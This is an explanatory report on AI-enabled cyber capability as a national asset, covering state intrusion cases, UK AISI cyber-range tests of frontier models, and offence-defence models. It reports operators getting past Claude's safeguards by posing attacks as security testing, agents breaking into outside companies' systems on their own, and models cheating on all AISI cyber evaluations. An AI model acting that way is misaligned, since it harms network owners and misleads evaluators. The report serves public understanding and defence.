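# AI-enabled cyber capability as a national asset: barriers, export controls and the contest between attack and defence

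## What is national cyber capability, and what is a "cyber wall"?

National cyber capability is a state's ability to break into, disrupt or defend computer networks. It includes the people who do the work, the tools they use and the access they have already gained to other people's systems. Intelligence services and armed forces usually hold the offensive part. Defence is more scattered, because private companies, such as water companies, run many of the networks a country depends on. A government can order its ministries to update their software, but it may have to persuade or regulate these companies to get them to do the same.

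States have used cyber capability for decades to spy, damage equipment and put pressure on opponents. For most of that time they relied on small numbers of human specialists, but since late 2025 AI systems have taken over much of the skilled work. Governments now treat the strongest of these systems as security assets. Some people also talk about protecting a country with a "cyber wall", a loose term that can refer to quite different barriers.

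### How an intrusion works

An intrusion often begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes it, but only on machines where somebody has installed the patch, so old flaws can stay useful to attackers long after the fix comes out. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so it has no patch. Intruders can also get in without a software flaw, by stealing a password or tricking an employee.

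From there the stages are roughly the same whoever is behind the intrusion. The attackers study the target and find a way in. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they spread through the network until they get to the data or equipment that matters. Then they copy the data, cause damage, or keep their access for later. These stages take time. According to an essay from CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, nobody can launch a sophisticated attack within hours or even days on a network they have not already entered, unless it is among the worst defended. A general can order a missile strike on a new target the same day, but the cyber equivalent may require someone to have broken in a year earlier.

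Defenders have a matching set of jobs. They find and patch flaws in their own systems, watch for signs of an intruder, cut off the machines an intruder has reached, and restore damaged systems from clean copies. They can fail at one stage and still limit the harm, for example by removing an intruder from the office network before he reaches the turbines. Patching is slow because operators have to test each change first, and a hospital or power plant cannot shut down whenever a supplier issues an update. People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when AI speeds up the work of both.

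### What states use it for

Espionage is the most familiar use of national cyber capability. In the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, intruders reached their victims through a trusted supplier by tampering with a network-management product that thousands of organisations had installed. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and said it could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. Officials thought the campaign had affected a much smaller number of organisations, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2021) gives as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. This suggests that the intruders gained far more access than they used. Russia denied involvement, CyberScoop reported in *White House slaps sanctions on Russian cyber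 activities*.

CyberScoop noted that some private analysts wondered how the SolarWinds operation differed from ordinary spying. The White House pointed to its scale and the possibility of disruption. Disruption is a concern in many other intrusions too, because access that lets a spy read files will often let a saboteur delete them, and the victim cannot tell from the access alone which the intruder intends.

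The standard example of sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010. Its makers built it to take over industrial control equipment and wreck machinery while hiding its presence. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from international nuclear inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed there. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the breakage, but badly made parts could also have caused it, and they could not confirm that the plant used the type of equipment Stuxnet targeted.

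Even if Stuxnet was responsible, the strategic effect was modest. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. In a follow-up a few weeks later, the same analysts judged that the attack had helped slow the programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium (Dawn, *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, 2011). The software also spread well beyond its target, and Albright and colleagues thought this might invite others to copy it.

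Pressure means hurting someone in order to change what they do. In late 2014 attackers calling themselves the "Guardians of Peace" broke into Sony Pictures, stole large amounts of data, disabled thousands of its computers, and threatened its staff and the cinemas that showed its films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The FBI's statement of 19 December, *Update in Sony Investigation* (U.S. Department of Justice), held the North Korean government responsible and said that the attack's "coercive nature", on top of the destruction, set it apart from other intrusions. The FBI cited similarities to earlier North Korean code and infrastructure but withheld some evidence to protect its sources, a common difficulty when governments blame each other for intrusions.

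The pressure worked for a few days. Sony cancelled the film's Christmas Day opening across the United States, according to East County Magazine's *FBI Issues Statement Confirming North Korea Launched Cyber Attacks on Sony* (2014), but then released it online and in a smaller number of cinemas. By then the attackers had also threatened cinemas with violence on the scale of 9/11, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the intrusion.

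Gaining access before a conflict is the hardest use of cyber capability to observe, because nothing happens for years. On 7 February 2024 the United States and several allies warned about a Chinese state-sponsored group that they call Volt Typhoon. In the announcement, TSA's *US and international partners publish cybersecurity advisory* (2024), officials wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the group was preparing destructive attacks that would endanger people's physical safety. The advisory itself, CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, contains the reasoning. (CISA is the US civilian cyber-defence agency, and critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a country.) The agencies had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some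 of them the group had kept its access for at least five years.

The agencies judged with high confidence that the group aimed to cause disruption in a future crisis, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. This is a well-supported inference, but the advisory describes only the means to cause disruption and no case in which the group did so. Smaller countries may also be at risk indirectly. Canada's cyber centre thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower, but expected Canada to suffer if American infrastructure went down, because the two countries' systems are connected.

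### A strange kind of asset

No one can measure a rival's cyber capability the way they can count its tanks by satellite or estimate a missile's range by watching a test. A state that demonstrates an exploit reveals to its target what to fix, so governments keep their best tools secret from rivals and usually from their own public. Estimates of who is ahead therefore rest on operations that went wrong or became public. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) argue that militaries develop and deploy cyber tools so differently from other weapons that this itself hinders international regulation.

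The asset also consists largely of people. CIRSD's list of what a state needs for sustained operations includes servers, developers who can write exploits, specialists who know which systems or data to go after, and the means to analyse terabytes of stolen material. Stuxnet illustrates the level of knowledge involved. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers knew things about the plant's control equipment that the international inspectors who regularly visited it did not. A state can buy software in a day but not a team like that, and if the team leaves for better-paid jobs, much of the capability goes with it.

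Unlike a tank, an exploit can also become useless in storage, because it stops working on every machine whose owner has removed the flaw it relies on. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the target must first detect the attack, find the flaw behind it, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then produce and install a patch. An attacker may get a good deal of use out of an exploit before the patch is installed, although some writers have concluded that such a weapon works only once.

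*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, provides the best-known figures on how long zero-days and their exploits last. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, as The Intercept (2017) reported. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. The researchers found no pattern that an owner could use to predict how long an exploit would last. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs had shorter lives. Once someone had found a flaw, building a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, according to RAND's summary, *Real-world zero-day software vulnerabilities* (2017).

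Exploits are therefore "perishable", but one that goes unnoticed can work for years. It loses its value when its use exposes it or someone else finds the same flaw. A state that wants to rely on exploits needs more than one and a way to replace those it loses. Other RAND work gives shorter average lifespans for vulnerabilities. The longest were about three years (1,115 and 1,078 days), for two categories of IT infrastructure software. The 2017 figures also date from a time when humans searched for flaws, and they may not hold once AI systems search continuously.

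### What AI changes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, which the developer can restrict or withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot later withdraw it.

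A shortage of skilled labour has limited cyber capability, because good specialists take years to train. AI lets a state buy this kind of labour by the hour or copy it from one machine to another.

This can happen easily in cyber operations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the whole domain is digital, so AI can work in it directly, and that useful training data comes cheaply from normal operations, experiments or systems that practise against themselves. However, RAND found that labour accounted for only a small part of what buyers paid for a zero-day exploit, while scarcity and the exploit's inherent value accounted for most of the price. Cheaper labour should therefore increase the number of exploits on both sides more than it lowers the price of each one.

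### Three kinds of wall

In the oldest sense, a cyber wall is a barrier that a government or company puts around a network, either cutting it off from the global internet or filtering what crosses the boundary. The barrier can surround a single plant or a whole country. For example, the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and Albright and colleagues thought that Stuxnet must have come in on a removable drive, perhaps carried unknowingly by an employee.

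A barrier around AI models limits who may use the systems that are best at attacking and defending networks, but leaves the networks themselves unchanged. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers, countries with some international influence but no leading AI developer, as "locked out" of the newest capabilities, and gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples of the leap they had missed. This kind of wall depends on the models staying closed, because a developer can no longer control who uses a model once its parameters are published.

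"Cyber wall" can also mean an automated national defence. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for AI-enabled defences that constantly watch for new attacks and vulnerabilities and deal with them before an adversary can exploit them. In *Leveraging AI for National Cyber Defense*, Carbone goes further and imagines an "AI Wall" around all of America's national security networks that might in time become impenetrable. He works for Everfox, which sells security products to governments, and part of his case rests on future advances in quantum computing. He also raises a good objection to his own idea, which is that AI has vulnerabilities like any other software, so an enemy can attack the wall itself.

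Nortal's *National cyber resilience in the age of AI*, also from a company with services to sell, is more cautious about what any such system can do: "No state, however well governed, will keep out every attack." The paper's aim is to stop attacks from being decisive, so that the country keeps working and the attacker puts in more than the result is worth. This is far from what most people picture when they hear the word "wall". Achieving it also takes good tools, and here two meanings of "wall" conflict, because the models that one government withholds from foreign attackers are the same ones that foreign defenders would want for finding flaws in their own systems.

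## How well can AI systems attack computer networks?

The most informative public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that often examines new models before their release. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that its experts build. A model gets a starting point and a goal, then works alone, running commands and reading the results, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Records of real attacks would better show what attackers achieve in practice, but the companies and governments that hold these records publish few of them and choose which ones to release.

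### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. CyberScoop reported that a later version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

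With ten attempts each, the gap between three and six could easily be luck. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the sort of equipment that Stuxnet targeted. In April, AISI noted, the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure then revealed little about how it would handle industrial equipment.

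Completing a long attack is much harder than completing each step separately, because a single failure can end the run. If a model had to complete a 32-step attack with no second tries, and succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time, it would finish in roughly 3 runs out of 10 (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). At 98.4 per cent, it would finish in about 6 out of 10. Real agents get second tries, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

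More computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used in a run added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers found no point at which adding more stopped helping. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text, often short words or parts of longer ones) per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. A score of 3 in 10 therefore partly reflects the token limit AISI chose, and a state could use far more.

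These two ranges were easy in some important ways. AISI had arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain, which guaranteed a way through that a real attacker cannot count on. The networks also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The Decoder reported that the results could not establish whether it could break into a well-defended network.

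AISI sees attack capability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, rather than something developers train for, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any country that builds a strong general-purpose model will probably also get a capable attacker, even if it didn't set out to build one.

### Zero Energy

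AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has much stronger security than earlier ranges. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped to build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's GCHQ spy agency that protects the country's networks, helped to review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate parts for office, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators' sensitive work, and automated protection software on the computers. The model had to gain administrator control of the research systems. The builders had not planted a route, so nobody knew beforehand whether this was possible.

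AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of the Zero Energy simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve runs is a small sample, but luck is a less likely explanation for these results than for the scores on The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 per cent, its chance of succeeding in all twelve runs would be only about one in twenty.

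AISI had spent five months building and securing the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The models were given a goal and no further instructions. When they met a service they could not get past, they formed hypotheses about it, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. An attacker who only knows established methods will struggle once defenders have closed the known holes, but a model that can do original research on an unfamiliar system is a threat even to these better-defended networks.

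Such attacks are also cheap. Help Net Security reported that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a state could try to attack a thousand networks of similar size for about $170,000, which is less than many governments would pay to employ a few specialists for a year. That figure excludes the cost of getting access in the first place and of using whatever the model finds.

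### The missing security team

A set-up error in AISI's test let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore skipped some of the work of getting in from outside. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately in the next version. The error probably does not explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

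The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Protection software ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network, and no human or AI responded to alarms. A model that spends fifteen hours experimenting on a network is likely to leave traces, and a good team might cut it off long before it finished. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added, in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

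Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, provides some separate evidence on evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short individual tasks. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, against 94 for Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85. Yet the two were almost level in evasion, at 52 and 51 per cent, even though Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never did. A security team might therefore have made a great difference to AISI's result.

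The other two scores are consistent with the way failures compound over a long attack. A system that succeeds at each task 85 per cent of the time will complete a job that needs ten such tasks in a row only about one time in five, while one with a 100 per cent success rate will complete it every time. This cannot fully explain the jump on Zero Energy, which also required original research that short tasks may not test.

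Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy "hardened", and Astra beat it every time. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy was small, its software lacked the patches issued from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A bank or defence ministry with an up-to-date network and people monitoring it is a harder target.

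OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model qualifies if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles a test of the second condition. It provides much less evidence about the first because it was one simulated company network.

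Several other features of the range could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. The simulated company kept everything on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It had no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in a real company, which made it harder to attack in those respects. Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many live networks, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK business networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

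AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission matters because a state would almost certainly pair them with its existing specialists. A specialist could provide the initial access, notice when the model was making no progress, and judge when it was about to be detected.

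The models also ran with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so the results reflect what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A criminal who rents a closed model has to get past its safeguards and the developer's monitoring, but a state with its own model doesn't, nor does anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests.

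### How fast the models are improving

To compare models over time, AISI uses a set of narrower tasks and records how long a human expert would take on each. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the expert's time rather than the model's, that it can complete four times out of five. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon can usually complete a task that would take an expert an hour.

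In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first estimate implies that the horizon almost triples each year, and the second that it grows nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as unsure whether this was "an isolated break" or the start of a new, faster trend.

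Time horizons are an imperfect guide to what a model could do to a real network. AISI calls them inexact predictors because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. The February estimate also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many, so that limit would have stopped such a run soon after it started. AISI has since found that raising the limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve, so any doubling time depends partly on the limit chosen.

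Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also began to exceed what AISI's set of tasks could measure. Once a model passes nearly all of the tasks, they cannot show how much better the next model is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless somebody reads the record of what it did, which is a large job when runs last tens of millions of tokens.

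Not everyone agrees that progress has sped up. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, describes frontier capabilities as "on trend". It accepts that the results are extraordinary and notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cyber tests. The disagreement may be small, since a steep trend can produce remarkable models even if it continues unchanged, and the forum and AISI may be extrapolating from different measurements. On AISI's measurements, though, the two models were clearly above the trend line.

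After Zero Energy, AISI wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. That lack of evidence is a weak basis for prediction. AISI's forecasting record is more persuasive, because its recent errors have been in the same direction. It underestimated the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it expected Zero Energy to outlast the year.

### Attacks on real organisations

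AI agents can break into real networks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside companies' systems by themselves. It is much harder to find out how successful hostile users are when they deliberately use AI to attack networks.

The best-documented case is still GTG-1002, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of examining targets, looking for weaknesses and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and made the main decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output also included invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the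 operators had to check it.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures a share of the work, which may be quite different from a share of the difficulty. The person who picks the target and decides what to do with the stolen files might do a tenth of the work and still determine whether the operation achieves anything. Anthropic was also judging its own product from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Even so, GTG-1002 provides evidence that the ranges lack, because the operators used a public model with its safeguards on and got round them partly by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing.

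The campaign predates Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so its low success rate is a poor guide to what a similar group could do now. Invented results may also be less of a problem with newer models. The Astra models reached the goal on Zero Energy in every completed run, which a model that relied on its own false claims would not have done.

By late 2026, reports of AI-assisted attacks on governments had become more common but gave little more detail than earlier ones. The Jakarta Post mentions separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget names Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, and says some of its online services were down for days after an "AI-powered" hack.

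Neither article identifies the attacker or explains what the AI did. "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email to an agent that carried out the whole intrusion. The length of the outage does not show how much the AI contributed, because defenders often shut services down themselves while they remove an intruder. Engadget mentions the attack in an article about Zero Energy but offers no evidence that the attackers used either Astra model. For now, the case shows that serious disruption at a large government department followed an attack in which AI reportedly played some part, but not that the disruption depended on AI.

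### The NCSC's figures and warnings

National statistics might show an effect that single cases cannot. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 of them and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Its Early Warning service also alerted 8,500 organisations to possible compromises of their systems.

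These totals cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI. They also depend on how many victims choose to report and on the NCSC's threshold for "nationally significant", so a change from one year to the next would mean little unless both had stayed the same. The year ended just before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so the figures don't include any effect the newest models have had on attacks in Britain.

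The NCSC's forecasts are much more definite than its statistics. On 3 November 2026 it warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. It also judged that ransomware (which locks a victim's data until the victim pays) using AI was "highly likely" to hit that infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, named China as the state best placed to use AI in this way, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. China, Russia and Iran have denied similar accusations in the past.

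Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessors draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, so they may know of operations that have never become public. But they also work for an organisation whose job is to persuade companies to spend more on security, and Horne complained in the same speech that British organisations had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

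The NCSC's claim about how AI helps attackers, however, is fairly modest and has more support. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale, without changing what they want. Horne likewise said that AI had not led to new kinds of attack, and that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and use in far greater numbers. The NCSC's incident data fit this account. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in an internet-facing system, a deceptive message, the misuse of a genuine account, or a weakness in a remote-access service.

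Zero Energy is a partial exception, because there the models devised new techniques when familiar ones were not enough. An attacker who can get in through an unpatched server or a stolen password doesn't need new techniques. For the many organisations that still leave such openings, the price of $168 a run probably matters more than the originality of the attack.

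## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Strategists use the term "offence–defence balance" for the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing or limiting the attack. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested measuring it either by how much each side gets for what it spends or by how much a state gains from moving first (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*). Most later writers used only the first. By this measure, if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour.

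Offence-defence theory was developed with armies and territory in mind. Success is fairly easy to judge when an army takes a province, but harder when an intruder gets only half the files he wanted, or gets them a month too late. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore treat success as a matter of degree and probability, and they define a balance only for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of opponents. The balance for stealing a ministry's email differs from the balance for wrecking a power station's turbines, and AI could shift one without shifting the other.

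### The case for attack, and Slayton's objection

Slayton (2017) reports in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that most scholars and policymakers think cyberspace favours the attacker, but disagrees with them. The usual argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, while defenders have more bureaucracy and need tools that work reliably.

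The same work also lists advantages for defenders: they outnumber attackers, attacks take time, and an attacker has to get through every layer of defence. This last point is consistent with an attacker needing only one way into a network, because getting in is only one stage of an intrusion.

In some respects, AI strengthens the usual case that attackers have the advantage. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. An attacker can run an unreliable agent a thousand times and use the one attempt that succeeds, whereas a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network even once causes a serious problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality,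 a constraint that attackers don't have, but it leaves open which side AI helps more.

Slayton thinks sweeping claims of this kind are misguided. In her view, each side weighs what an operation is worth against what it costs, so a balance between attack and defence exists only for a particular pair of opponents with particular skills. In her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she argues that attack and defence require similar skills and that both get easier as an organisation becomes better at managing complex technology.

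Slayton's main case is Stuxnet. She concludes from it that attackers lose much of their advantage when the target is physical equipment. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and a poor basis for a general theory, but agreed with her that talented security staff are important.

If skill matters this much, AI matters because it supplies skill to people who lack it, but some of them can use it much sooner than others. A criminal can rent a model and use it against a target the same afternoon, while a water company has to find out which machines it owns and get permission to change them, all without interrupting the water supply.

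### Running out of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that when attackers and defenders both put in more effort, this helps attackers at first and defenders later. AI has roughly the effect of increasing both sides' effort in the search for vulnerabilities.

In their model, a piece of software contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, both at random. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever he finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the number he can expect is:

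min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find the same number. If each finds two, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If each finds four, the attacker can expect 2.4. But if each finds eight, the number falls to 1.6, because the defender already knows about most of what the attacker finds, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

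Garfinkel and Dafoe compare investing in defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, but a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Defenders with limited resources may therefore see little return on their spending for a long time before they see a large one.

One of the model's strong assumptions is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. For this reason, they considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

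Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws while the search goes on, but this has become harder to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that people with little or no programming knowledge now create software with AI, and that some of it ends up in company systems. To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than people and AI add them.

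The model also treats everyone who wants a flaw patched as a single defender, from Google's researchers to a dentist with a ten-year-old computer. In the model, a flaw becomes useless to attackers once Google's researchers find it, but in practice the dentist's computer remains vulnerable until somebody installs the patch.

### The race to install a patch

A small calculation shows how much this delay can matter. Suppose an attacker finds a given flaw at an average rate of a per year and a defender at a rate of d, independently and at random. Patching takes T years after the defender's discovery. The chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the patch is in place is:

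1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−aT)

Here d/(a + d) is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first, and e^(−aT) is the chance that the attacker still hasn't found it when the patch goes in. The defender needs both, so the defender's chance of winning is their product, and the attacker's is one minus that product. The numbers below are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| Scenario | a | d | T | Chance the attacker finds it in time |
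|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 37% |
| Both search ten times faster | 5 | 10 | 0.1 years | 60% |
| Both search ten times faster, and patching speeds up tenfold | 5 | 10 | 0.01 years (under four days) | 37% |
| Only the attacker searches faster | 5 | 1 | 0.1 years | 90% |
| Only the defender searches faster | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 years | 9% |

AI that improves both sides' searching equally still helps the attacker here, unless patching speeds up too. The five-week wait for a patch is short compared with the two years the attacker needs on average at the starting point, but it is half of the ten weeks he needs in the 60 per cent case. In that case, even a defender who found every flaw immediately would lose to the attacker 39 per cent of the time while waiting for patches.

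The calculation measures how often the attacker finds a flaw in time, but not how long he can then use it. At the original search speeds, a flaw he finds in time stays open to him for about a year on average. When both sides search ten times faster, this falls to about seven weeks. He has more flaws to use, but less time to use each one. The shorter time is a problem for an attacker who needs months to prepare an operation, but makes little difference to one whose AI agents finish in a day.

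The calculation also leaves out that a published patch can reveal the flaw. Anyone can compare the software before and after the change to learn how to attack machines not yet patched. Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that official vulnerability notices used to contain too little detail for most attackers to work from. But one of the two built working exploits for several severe flaws within hours, using only the notices, the software's public change history and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

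Publishing a patch can greatly increase the attacker's chance, because attackers can study the patch to work out the flaw. Under the starting assumptions, if the defender publishes the patch as soon as he finds the flaw and attackers need 18 days on average to work it out, the attacker's chance rises from 37 to 91 per cent. If everyone installed the patch in under four days, that chance would fall to 45 per cent. Keeping the patch secret would not solve the problem, because the people who need it could not install it.

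T is also unlikely to stay fixed as the number of known flaws rises. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue that defenders have limited capacity to clear, and more attackers can target each flaw the longer it waits. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the same five people install the patches, the wait gets longer. The paper treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and in one scenario defenders patch fast enough but still fall behind because they find flaws too slowly.

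Intruders with a stolen password do not need to exploit a software flaw, and a security team may catch those who do exploit one before they cause any harm.

### What AI has done for defenders

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA and a sister agency for health ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a large-scale test of automated defence. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

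In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), across 54 million lines of code, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, a number it later corrected. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

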